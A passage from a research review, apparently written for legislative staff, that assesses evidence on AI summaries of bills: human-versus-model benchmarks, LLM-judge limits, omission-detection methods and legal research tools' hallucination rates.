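Raters preferred the human summary to the model's in 66–90% of pairings, depending on the model. Human summaries scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. GPT and Claude scored higher than the human summaries on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. An aide who reads only an AI summary could therefore easily misjudge it, because its strongest quality, coherence, is the only one of the three that a reader can judge without opening the bill.

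These figures combine all five datasets, so they are not results for legislation alone. Liu and colleagues give separate scores for EU laws in an appendix, but only for 24 documents, one in each language. The table shows how far human summaries scored above the average for the five models. A minus sign means the models scored higher.

| Quality | Official summaries | Newly written human summaries |
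|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Faithfulness | +0.38 | +0.44 |
| Coherence | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.07 |

The official summaries beat the AI summaries on informativeness and faithfulness by more for EU law than for any other dataset, though only slightly more for faithfulness. With 24 documents, this ordering could be partly luck, but it is still a reason to doubt that laws are easy for AI to summarize.

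The official summaries have been online for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. To check whether this affected the results, Liu and colleagues paid people to write new summaries without AI, allowing up to two hours for each. The human lead grew slightly, which they took as a sign that the main test had favoured the models. For EU law, another possible explanation is that some official summaries lost points for also covering other laws, whereas the new ones covered only the law the raters were given.

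Liu and colleagues also ran four automated checkers that split each summary into claims and looked for support in the source. For EU laws, the average score was about 85% for official summaries, 80% for Claude's and 78–79% for those of the other four models. Professional writers are unlikely to have got 15% of their claims wrong, so the checkers probably rejected many true statements, including some about laws they could not see. Claude's score therefore doesn't imply a 20% hallucination rate. The gap of five to seven points between official and AI summaries is more meaningful than the scores themselves, though it may understate the difference, because the mismatch between summaries and laws lowers only the human writers' scores.

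The raters had at least an undergraduate education and native-level command of the language, but they were not lawyers. To qualify, they had to pass a test of how closely their scores matched those of experts, including one with a doctorate in EU law, and only 167 of 787 candidates passed. Raters like these could catch a wrong date or a missing section, but they would be less likely to notice that a summary had blurred the meaning of a defined term. It is hard to tell whether missing such errors would have helped the models or the human writers.

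The prompts could also have affected the result in either direction. For EU laws, the models had detailed instructions to cover scope, obligations, defined terms and effective dates, and to keep "shall" distinct from "may". Few aides would write a prompt this thorough. In a smaller test across all five datasets, replacing the detailed prompts with a single sentence raised the human win rate on faithfulness from 68% to 74%. Asking the models to list the main claims and their evidence before writing lowered it to 65%.

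The models' 1,024-token output limit may have cut some AI summaries short. EU guidelines recommend 500–700 words for the key points of an official summary, and many languages need more tokens per word than English.

The models' mistakes could be subtle. Liu and colleagues asked each of the five models to write an abstract of the study's own paper, which was too new to be in the training data. All five abstracts contained at least one error, and there were eight in total. Claude wrote that the study used eight linguistic measures, when it used seven. GPT named the wrong model as the closest to human quality. This is only an illustration from one paper, but a bill summary with similar errors could give the wrong effective date or agency.

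### Why earlier studies favoured AI

Liu and colleagues were responding to several studies that had found AI summaries to be as good as human ones or better. In 2023, Pu, Gao and Wan found that people preferred AI summaries, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer needed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to write new summaries of news articles, and evaluators judged the best AI summaries to be about as good as the freelancers'.

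Liu and colleagues think such results partly reflect how researchers asked the question, because someone who only picks the better of two summaries may reward smooth writing and overlook missing information. This is plausible and fits the models' lead on coherence. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the raters in their study also ranked the summaries overall and still put the human ones ahead. They may have done so because they had just scored each summary on informativeness and faithfulness, which would have drawn their attention to the content.

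A second explanation is that some earlier studies counted anything not in the source as a hallucination, which penalises human writers who add accurate background. When Liu and colleagues applied this stricter rule, the models overtook the human writers on science papers, where the human summaries were news stories with plenty of added context. The human writers stayed ahead on the other four datasets, including EU law, so the choice of rule matters less for legislation than for science news.

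The type of document probably matters too. The opening lines of a news article often give the main point and most of what a reader needs to understand it, while a law may put its most important exception near the end. The news studies are good evidence that AI can write a summary people like, but weak evidence that it can find an exception like that in a law.

### Scores near 90 on American bills

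*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent BillSum test. The paper introduces a family of models from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, and compares them with competitors' models. Each model summarised BillSum's 3,269 federal test bills and 1,237 California bills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each summary against the official one for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination.

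The paper's main results give each model a single summarisation score. The score appears to combine the two sets of bills with two other tasks, stating the reason for a lawsuit in one sentence and listing the facts a court relied on. Thomson-1.0-Large and GLM-5.2 tied for the highest score, 90.0. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 86.3. Qwen3.5, the model Thomson Reuters had used as its starting point, scored lowest among the large models, at 82.5.

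The main problem with these scores is that the test may no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. Gemma 4 31B, which the paper groups with small models, scored 89.4, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest average across all the paper's benchmarks. A lesser concern is that Thomson Reuters has an obvious interest in a good result for its own model. However, the judge came from a competitor, and it did not obviously favour its own family, since the newer Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 84.8.

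Chen and colleagues write that public benchmarks lose their value because models' scores bunch together near the top and published answers end up in the training data. BillSum is vulnerable to the second problem because it has been public since 2019 and CRS posts its summaries online.

A score of 90 also doesn't mean that 90% of the summaries were correct. Suppose that the five criteria count equally and that a summary gets full marks on all of them except completeness, where it gets 50. Its average is:

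> (100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 50) / 5 = 90

This summary could leave out half of what the bill does and still match the best score in the paper.

These scores and CRS's 3% pass rate could therefore both be right. CRS rejected any summary that fell short of publication standards, while the LLM judge gave partial credit. CRS also tested free products that were probably about two years older. The two results do not show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from easier grading.

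Grading by lawyers would help. Thomson Reuters had 35 attorney editors compare its system with competitors, and they preferred its system in most of the comparisons on legal questions. But the editors wrote the tasks themselves, and only about 1% of the legal tasks (roughly 20 of 2,009) involved summarising, so their preferences provide very little evidence about how well the systems summarise bills.

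### Guessing the reasons for a bill

Policy staff often want to know the reasons for a bill as well as what it does. Lucau and Voicu tested whether six models could infer those reasons from descriptions of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law. Each model made five attempts per proposal to write the likely official justification, which Romanian lawmakers publish in a document called an *expunere de motive*. An LLM judge then compared the 450 outputs with the real documents.

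Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scored about 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models scored between 3.8 and 4.0. The models did best on routine proposals, such as those that put EU directives into national law, and worst on unusual political ones. A plan to set aside money for a particular religious institution was among the hardest.

These models had to guess at reasons that the text might not contain, whereas a summariser has the answer in the text, so their scores are not evidence about summaries. The generous judge may also partly explain the high scores, and 15 proposals is a small sample.

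The results are more useful as a warning about asking a chatbot to explain the purpose of a bill that doesn't state one. The answer is a guess based on similar bills, but it could look well informed. Claude Haiku usually identified the right kinds of argument, scoring 4.45 for coverage, but it scored only 4.09 for factual accuracy because it filled in some of them with invented article numbers, wrong dates or made-up institutional references.

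### What happens with longer documents

Staff need summaries most for long bills, and AI summaries probably get worse as documents get longer. Liu and colleagues divided their science papers into three equal groups by length and compared human and AI summaries in each. On informativeness, the human lead was 0.18 points for the shortest papers, 0.29 for the middle group and 0.54 for the longest. On faithfulness, the human lead rose from 0.26 for the shortest papers to 0.57 for the longest. On coherence, the models were 0.03 points ahead on the shortest papers but 0.13 behind on the longest.

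One likely reason is that language models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text. Longer documents also force harder choices about what to leave out. Kornilova and Eidelman found little relationship between the length of a bill and the length of its official summary. Most of the summaries are between 1,000 and 2,000 characters long. A 1,500-character summary is 30% as long as the shortest bills in BillSum and 7.5% as long as the longest, and it would be less than 0.5% as long as a 400,000-character bill.

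Bills may not follow the same pattern as science papers. Their numbered sections could help a model keep track of its position in the text, but long bills contain more definitions and cross-references, which would make them harder to summarize. The longest papers may also have been more technical, so length may not have been the only cause of the wider gap.

A direct test would need long laws with good reference summaries. Existing datasets of longer legal texts include *CJEUSumm*, in which Rataj, Steffes and colleagues matched decisions of the EU's top court with official press releases in up to 23 languages. It contains 26,218 pairs, and many decisions appear in more than one language. The decisions run to about 10,000 tokens, roughly twice as long as BillSum's longest bills. But a court decision explains how judges resolved a dispute, so a good score on *CJEUSumm* would not show that a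 model can follow a long list of amendments to other laws.

### From an average score to a single bill

Benchmark scores are averages over many documents, while an aide usually has to decide whether to trust one summary. If a model makes a material error in 5% of its bill summaries, about 10 of every 200 summaries an aide reads will contain one, and the aide can't tell from the benchmark score which ones.

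Errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across bills. Suppose 5% of summaries contain errors, half of the bills amend existing law, and all of the errors are in summaries of those bills. The error rate is then 10% for amending bills and zero for the rest. An aide who relied on the 5% average would trust summaries of amending bills too much and the other summaries too little. Separate scores for amending bills, tax bills or very long bills would be more useful than a single figure.

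Another limitation of comparing AI summaries with a reference summary is that the reference is written for a general audience. If the official summary of a clinic bill leaves out the exception for hospital-operated clinics, an AI summary that also omits it may still get full marks for completeness. But that exception is the most important part of the bill for an aide whose district's only clinic is hospital-operated. Some omission tests avoid this problem by checking summaries against key facts from the source instead of a reference summary.

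Benchmarks also compare AI summaries with human summaries that often don't exist when an aide needs them. Professionals wrote the EU summaries following official guidelines, and the people who wrote the new ones had up to two hours. An aide with an obscure bill and ten minutes before a meeting has neither a professional summary nor two hours to write one. Even if official summaries are clearly better than AI ones, an AI summary might still be better than what the aide could write in ten minutes, but none of these benchmarks tested that comparison.

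## Tests of what AI summaries leave out

An evaluator has to decide what a summary should contain before counting what it omits. Most researchers who have tried this used medical records, court cases or meeting transcripts. None appears to have measured how often AI summaries of bills leave out something important.

### Why missing facts are hard to count

Omissions are harder to detect than added or altered facts because nothing in a summary marks what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder they are for LLM judges to detect in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each made up of a correct note and a copy with one error. The copy was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. Eight versions of an LLM judge scored the notes against the transcript of the consultation.

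The judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% of pairs with a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Judging a single note, as a judge would in practice, was harder still. The judge that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission, barely more than the 6.5% of complete notes it flagged. The judges ran without extended reasoning, and might do better with it.

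This is a reason to be wary of completeness scores from LLM judges, such as those used in Chen and colleagues' results for US bills. The risk is smaller for those results because the official summaries gave the judge specific facts to look for.

Evaluators also have to agree on which facts matter. Fox and colleagues had two LLMs grade the importance of the same clinical details without detailed criteria. The LLMs' agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models using a written rubric reached 0.66. The second test used different models and details, so the rubric may not explain the whole improvement.

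### One bill, two readers

Readers may need different facts from a summary, even if a rubric can make evaluators consistent. The table uses a hypothetical bill that creates a tax credit for making homes accessible to disabled people. It shows which facts a tax policy aide and a disability policy aide would each need, and which ones an AI summary includes.

| Key fact | Tax aide | Disability aide | In the summary |
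|---|---|---|---|
| The credit covers 30% of the cost, up to $3,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It cannot exceed the income tax a household owes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Households with incomes above $250,000 cannot claim it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ending a business deduction pays for it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The tax agency must report its cost by 2030 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A doctor must certify the disability | No | Yes | No |
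| Renters need their landlord's written consent | No | Yes | No |
| It does not affect eligibility for disability benefits | No | Yes | No |

The summary leaves out 4 of the 8 facts, an omission rate of 50%. But it leaves out only 1 of the 5 facts relevant to the tax aide (20%) and 4 of the 5 relevant to the disability aide (80%). The disability aide might tell the member that the bill would give a disabled constituent up to $3,000, even though one who owes no income tax would get nothing.

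A summary's choice of facts can also favour one side of an argument. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), raters judged how well summaries of court decisions covered the key facts and whether they seemed to favour a particular party, such as a defence attorney.

### Scoring a summary against a list of key facts

The most direct way to measure omissions is to list the key facts, then mark each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for witness testimony. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used a similar method to test 12 models on 100 civil rights lawsuits.

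Their checklist came from *ExpertLongBench* (2025), whose developers spent about 11 hours designing it with legal researchers. The checklist has 26 items, including the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. For each item, an LLM found the relevant details in the AI summary and in an expert's summary of the same case, then compared them. For items with a single answer, a full match earned 1 point, a partial match 0.5 and a mismatch 0. If the expert's summary of a clinic bill gave a start date of October 1, 2028, an AI summary with only "2028" would presumably get half a point. When an item had several answers, such as a list of court rulings, the LLM matched them one by one.

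Dou and colleagues' two main scores are recall, the share of the expert summary's checklist facts that the AI summary also contains, and precision, the share of the AI summary's checklist facts that match the expert's. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the checklist in its prompt but still missed or misstated about 45% of the experts' checklist facts (55.3% recall). Its precision was 66.6%.

Dou and colleagues conclude that these models are more likely to omit key information than to hallucinate. Their scores don't separate the two errors cleanly, since a wrong date lowers both recall and precision. Precision also falls when a model adds a true fact that the expert left out, so the precision scores overstate hallucination. Even so, 10 of the 12 models had precision at least 10 points higher than their recall, which makes the conclusion fairly convincing for these lawsuits.

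Some of the omissions may be due to the models writing shorter summaries. For the longest cases, expert summaries averaged about 1,200 words, while most of the commercial models wrote 500–800. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may leave out less.

Knowing which details summaries omit is probably more useful to policy staff than knowing the overall omission rate. Gemini scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but no more than 0.12 on any of the three settlement items. Only 8 of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so those scores are imprecise. The difference still makes sense, because settlement details usually appear near the end of a case's documents, while the parties' names recur throughout. An exception or expiry date in a bill is more like a settlement term, since the bill may mention it only once.

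Models found more of these details when they worked through the documents in chunks and updated a checklist as they went. Their recall was 28 points higher than the average for the five best models' summaries. However, a checklist doesn't have to be as brief as a summary, and mistakes from one chunk often carried over into the next.

A checklist can also leave things out. Of the expert summaries, 78% contained facts the checklist didn't cover, with an average of 6.8 such facts. A checklist for bills might cover amounts, dates and eligibility but miss an unrelated repeal in the final section.

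Listing facts first also clearly helps LLM judges, but they still miss most notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in each transcript, then check whether the note contained each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version that did everything in one prompt caught 36.9% but wrongly flagged 6.2%.

### Learning importance from past summaries

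Another approach is to learn what matters from summaries professionals have already written. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) did this with records from 5,000 hospital admissions. Each record had about 580 sentences, along with a clinician's summary of the stay. An LLM labelled each sentence by whether the summary stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. Lin and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences in a new record a clinician would include.

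To check an AI summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the patient's record by predicted importance. An LLM then looks for each of the top 100 in the summary, and OmitEHR reports the missing ones as possible omissions. The check costs between 3 and 13 cents and takes less than 20 seconds.

Lin and colleagues tested OmitEHR on summaries that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for 25 hospital admissions. They compared it with a pipeline in which an LLM judged the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions from each method without knowing which method had found them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.3 from the LLM pipeline. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 from OmitEHR and 0.7 from the pipeline.

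The result is good evidence that past summaries can teach a model what to look for. Omissions were also common. In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one that both clinicians considered meaningful. But the clinicians saw only ten candidates from each method and did not search the full records for others, so 5.6 is not an estimate of the total number of omissions per summary. They also saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate's context, which may have made some omissions seem more important.

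The gap between 5.6 and 2.8 shows that two clinicians reviewing the same patient often disagreed about what the summary should include. An aide who works on tax and one who works on disability would probably disagree more, because they have different jobs.

Congress could build a similar tool from its decades of CRS summaries. The tool would learn what CRS usually includes, which may not be what a particular aide needs. If CRS summaries rarely mention rules about landlords' consent, the tool would probably rank such a rule as unimportant, and the disability aide would get no warning. Lin and colleagues suggest adapting their model to the reader's specialty. For Congress, that could mean training it on memos by aides who cover different subjects, but offices seldom publish those memos.

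### Changing one fact in the source

A third method tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change that fact in the source but leave the summary as it is. They then measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. That probability should fall if the summary states the fact and barely move if it omits it.

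The calculation uses the probability that the model assigns to each token of the summary, given the source and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm of each probability and averaging them gives a score for the whole summary. The method then compares the scores for the two versions of the source:

> dependence on the fact = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the changed source

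Consider a clinic bill that takes effect in 2028, and a copy in which the year is 2030. A summary that gives the year as 2028 might score −1.20 with the original and −1.35 with the copy, a difference of 0.15. A summary with no date might score −1.30 and −1.31, a difference of only 0.01. The low second figure suggests that this summary omits the date. (All four scores are invented.)

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In one pair, the first summary gave the share of primary schools doing well as nearly three quarters, while the second gave only "a large share". The researchers replaced the figure in the source with two thirds, one half and one third in turn, then averaged the effects.

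Across four models, the method ranked a summary with an omission as more suspicious than a complete one 76–83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best of the other methods Karkehabadi and colleagues tried reached 64%. When they assigned the changes to the wrong summaries, the result for single changes fell to 53–55%, so the method responds to the particular fact that changed.

The method also responds to wording, which is a serious weakness. Rewriting the source without changing its meaning could make a summary less likely. With this effect subtracted, the method ranked summaries correctly only 59–62% of the time. In one case it failed to distinguish a summary that said "two years" from one that said "several years". A similar mistake could hide the fact that a summary leaves out a bill's expiry date.

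The method is also of little direct use to an aide, because someone has to choose the fact to test. An aide who already knows that the effective date matters can look for it in the summary. The method better suits researchers who want to test many summaries for the same kinds of fact, if they have access to a model's probabilities. They would also need to try it on longer texts, because Karkehabadi and colleagues used source passages of up to 3,500 characters, while even the shortest bills in the BillSum dataset have 5,000.

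### Incomplete summaries of court decisions

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of 13 models on Korean court decisions, gives the clearest example of a legal omission. In one case, Korea's Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because one party lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. A summary stated this conclusion correctly but left out the evidence about that person's capacity, a finding that the person's court filing was still valid, and why the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning. The model Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary as correct.

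TriBench-Ko calls this kind of summary "directionally correct, materially incomplete". A legislative equivalent would correctly say that a bill expands a benefit but leave out who remains excluded.

The models in TriBench-Ko read a decision and a prepared summary, then answered yes or no to whether the summary was correct. On summaries with omissions and their correct counterparts, the models averaged 60% accuracy, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 58%. On the equivalent test for hallucinations, they averaged 86%.

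The summaries in each test came from only 11 court decisions, so these percentages are rough. The wording of the questions may also have lowered the omission score. The sample prompts in TriBench-Ko ask whether a summary is accurate or appropriate, and a model could reasonably answer yes if everything in it is true. Still, the gap between omissions and hallucinations is large, and Fox and colleagues found a similar one in clinical notes. Together, these results are good evidence that quickly asking an LLM to check a summary will catch more invented claims than missing ones.

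### The missing test on legislation

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report an omission rate for AI summaries of bills, statutes or regulations. The closest results are completeness scores from Chen and colleagues, who don't report them separately in their main results, and informativeness ratings from Liu and colleagues, which don't count missing facts.

Other research on legal text describes omissions but not how often they occur. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), on simplified legal text, gives the example of a maximum coverage amount that disappears when a model rewrites a clause. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) notes that models can leave out how long a company keeps data or when the company shares it, in answers that otherwise look complete. Bills contain the same kinds of detail, such as caps, deadlines and conditions.

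A small study of bills would be feasible. The expert summaries that Dou and colleagues used took one to four hours each, so experts could probably list the key facts of 100 bills in 100–400 hours. Deciding whose key facts to use would be harder. Making separate lists for two or three kinds of aide would take longer, but it would let researchers measure how much the omission rate depends on the reader.

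### Whether omissions or unsupported claims are more common

Researchers disagree about whether omissions or hallucinations are the bigger problem. Lin and colleagues write that omissions are the most common failure in AI summaries of medical records. They tested only for omissions, so their own experiment can't show this, but they cite two studies that counted both. In one, clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 summaries of patients' charts. In the other, 47% of emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54–86% of all errors.

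Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, reached the opposite conclusion about summaries of clinical trials. Three models each summarized 200 trials for three audiences: healthcare providers, patients, and insurers or other payers. The 1,800 summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55 out of 3. They scored above 2.29 on covering the trial's outcomes, which is closer to measuring omissions.

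This finding comes from one person, who scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries. An automatic measure scored all 1,800, but its scores had almost no correlation with that person's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06), so the larger sample adds little evidence about how common such claims were.

Even so, both sides could be right about the documents they studied. A hospital record can contain hundreds of sentences, so a short summary has to leave out most of them, including some that matter. Williams gave the models only seven fields from each trial's record, such as its purpose, treatments and results, and asked for 150–200 words. A summary of that length can cover much of a short record. It may also have room for background that the record doesn't contain, especially when it is meant to explain a trial to patients.

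The scoring method also affects the results. Williams had one category for unsupported claims but spread omissions over several, including outcomes, safety and selective reporting, so a missing side effect might lower only the safety score. Williams also scored how serious the problems were, while the chart study counted individual errors and the emergency department study counted how many summaries had errors.

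Those last two methods can give different answers about which type of error is more common, even for the same summaries. If five of ten summaries have one unsupported claim each and four have five omissions each, there are 20 omissions and 5 unsupported claims, but more summaries contain an unsupported claim than an omission.

Omissions are probably the more common error when a model condenses a long document. The evidence for this is better because it includes several medical studies as well as Dou and colleagues' work on lawsuits. It is weaker for short documents, and it doesn't show which error does more harm.

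### How far medical findings apply to bills

The medical studies are more useful for showing how omissions happen than for estimating how often they happen in bill summaries. In any field, condensing a long text means leaving out facts, but the omission rates are unlikely to carry over because bills differ from medical records in several ways.

Fox and colleagues found that the clinical notes they built stated about a third of their facts, and roughly half of the critical ones, more than once. A bill is more likely to state an exception only once, which gives a model fewer chances to pick it up.

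A list of key facts for an amending bill has to draw on the law the bill changes as well as the bill itself, whereas a list for a patient's record needs only the record. Clinicians reading a patient's record also share the goal of caring for that patient, while aides reading the same bill may work for constituents with opposing interests.

These differences suggest that the more common error will vary by type of bill. In a summary of a 400-page spending bill, omissions are likely to be the bigger problem, as they were in the long hospital records and lawsuits. A two-page bill that amends an existing law is more like Williams's trial records. There is less to leave out, but a model given only the bill may explain the current law from memory, which makes unsupported claims more likely.

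## Hallucination rates of legal research tools and what they say about summaries

The AI error rates that legislators are most likely to hear come from tests in which AI tools answered legal questions rather than summarised bills. In two studies by researchers at Stanford and Yale, chatbots hallucinated at least 58% of the time and legal research tools 17–33% of the time. A model has to recall or find the relevant law to answer such questions, but to summarise a bill it mostly has to condense a text it already has.

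### What chatbots remembered about court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how well four models from 2023 (ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2) answered questions about US court cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal courts and ran more than 800,000 queries. Some questions were simple, such as which judge wrote the opinion, while others were about what the court had decided. The prompts identified the case but did not include its text.

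Dahl and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the legal facts. They checked answers to nine of the 14 kinds of question against existing records. For the other five, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but this method misses errors that the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum rate. For questions about a case's central holding (the legal rule it established), the minimum was 63%. The models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on those from the lowest federal courts.

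The published hallucination rates range from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. People also quote 58–82%, which appears in a later paper by several of the same researchers. That paper credits the range to Dahl and colleagues but doesn't explain why the maximum is lower, so 58–88% is safer to cite. An early version of the Dahl study did not include ChatGPT 4, and its lowest rate was 69%, for GPT-3.5, according to The Hill.

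None of these figures measures errors in summaries. Dahl and colleagues studied only misstatements of the law. They did not study answers that conflict with a text in the prompt, though they call such conflicts a major concern in summarising.

### Research tools that look up the law

Legal research companies try to reduce such errors with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use them instead of relying on its training. In early 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG cut hallucinations in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

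In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that kind of claim on three tools between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. The questions included bar exam problems, questions about disagreements between courts and recent changes in the law, and questions with false premises.

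An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, missed the question or gave no source. The last column of the table shows the hallucination rate with incomplete answers excluded.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
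| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a full answer. When it did give one, it was wrong nearly half the time.

Answer length also matters, because a single false statement was enough for the whole answer to count as a hallucination. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same number of errors per word, its rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools. These figures are percentages of answers rather than of individual claims, so they are not unsupported-claim rates.

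Jeff Pfeifer, a chief product officer at LexisNexis, disputed the result in a statement to Legal Dive. He said the company's own data suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", but the statement did not include them. He also said Lexis+ AI provides "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that users can follow a link to the source and check it.

A real source can still contradict the answer. In the researchers' tests, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, but omitted the fact that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck it down in the very decision the tool cited. An aide who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

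Pfeifer's best point was about timing. LexisNexis released a new version of its system in late April 2024, just as Magesh and colleagues finished testing Lexis+ AI, and they acknowledge that their results don't cover the new version. They also deliberately chose difficult questions, and write that their rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. The study is convincing evidence that RAG had not eliminated hallucinations by spring 2024, but it is a poor basis for estimating the error rate of a research tool in December 2026, and a worse one for estimating how often a summary is wrong.

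### What models remember about statutes

Policy staff usually need to know what a statute says, and models seem to remember statutes better than court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus answer 21 essay questions in several ways. A law school graduate then checked all 3,016 references to laws and precedents in the answers. A reference counted as a hallucination if its name or number did not match a real law or precedent, or if a quotation contradicted the original.

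By this definition, the models hallucinated 66.9% of their references to precedents but only 14.8% of their references to laws. These rates combine all three models, and OpenAI's o3 strongly influences them because it made about 60% of the references and 80% of the hallucinated ones.

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) found that a model can name a real statute and still describe it wrongly. They gave three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 100 everyday legal problems, such as a landlord keeping a deposit, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to name the relevant law, with the exact section, and summarise it from memory. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the real text.

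A summary counted as a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects, and as a major one if it was not. One minor hallucination gave California's 21-day deadline for returning deposits correctly but cited the wrong subsection. In a major one, the model described a section about appeals against parole decisions as a power to issue arrest warrants.

The hallucination rate, counting both kinds, was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. For major hallucinations alone, it was 24%, 37% and 46%. Only 0.5% of responses named a law that did not exist, so an aide who only checked that each law existed would have missed nearly all the errors.

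Hallucinations may be especially common for state laws. In Sydney, 39% of the responses that cited Australia's national employment law contained a hallucination, compared with all 32 that cited the New South Wales tenancy law. Curran and colleagues suspect that models hallucinate more about laws that appear less often in their training data. If so, staff in small US states would face a higher risk. The researchers did not test this explanation, however, and the models they tested are now about two years old.

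Curran and colleagues also asked every question ten times. The more often a model repeated an answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to be wrong. An aide could therefore ask a question about a law several times and treat varying answers as a sign that the model may be wrong, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

### Why supplying the text helps

Choi and colleagues also tested whether models hallucinate less when given the text of the law. One version of the exam prompt contained sample answers, and another added the text of the relevant laws. With the laws supplied, Claude's hallucination rate fell from 17.6% to 5.1% and o3's from 30.8% to 22.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 11.5% to 10.2%.

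The number of hallucinated references fell along with the rate, from 53 to 18 for Claude and from 177 to 126 for o3, so the rate did not fall only because the models made more correct references to the laws they were given. The benefit for laws alone may be larger than these figures suggest, because the rates also include references to precedents, whose text the models did not get. Choi and colleagues don't report laws and precedents separately for each version.

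A summary of a supplied bill will probably contain fewer inventions than an answer from memory, because the model doesn't have to recall the bill or search a database, where it might find the wrong document. Poor searches contributed to 47% of the hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues found in Lexis+ AI, and sources that did not apply to the question contributed to 38%. (Some hallucinations had more than one cause.) An aide who pastes the correct bill into a chatbot avoids both problems for anything the bill itself contains.

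The model can still misread the text. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 61% of Westlaw's, or about 5% and 20% of all their answers. In one case, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the game's company. If a bill opens with findings, a model could similarly present the sponsors' claims as established facts or requirements.

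These percentages should not be applied to bill summaries, because the questions were hard and the tools are old. Magesh and colleagues say that research on summarisation should measure errors against the text in the prompt rather than facts about the world. The tests of summaries of EU laws and US bills come closer to doing this.

### Why errors return when a bill amends existing law

Suppose an aide gives a model only the text of a bill that replaces "$50,000" with "$80,000" in section 12(b) of a law. The bill includes both amounts but may not specify whether the money is a grant, a loan or a fine, or who gets it. To explain the amendment, the model has to recall section 12(b), much as the models had to recall laws in the study by Curran and colleagues.

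A few claims about existing law can make a whole summary much less reliable. Imagine a summary with ten claims, eight about the text of the bill and two about current law. Assume that the model gets 1% of the claims about the bill wrong and 15% of those about current law, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is:

> 1 − (0.99^8 × 0.85^2) ≈ 0.33, or 33%

If the prompt also contained the current law and this cut the error rate to 1% for all ten claims, the chance would be:

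> 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10, or 10%

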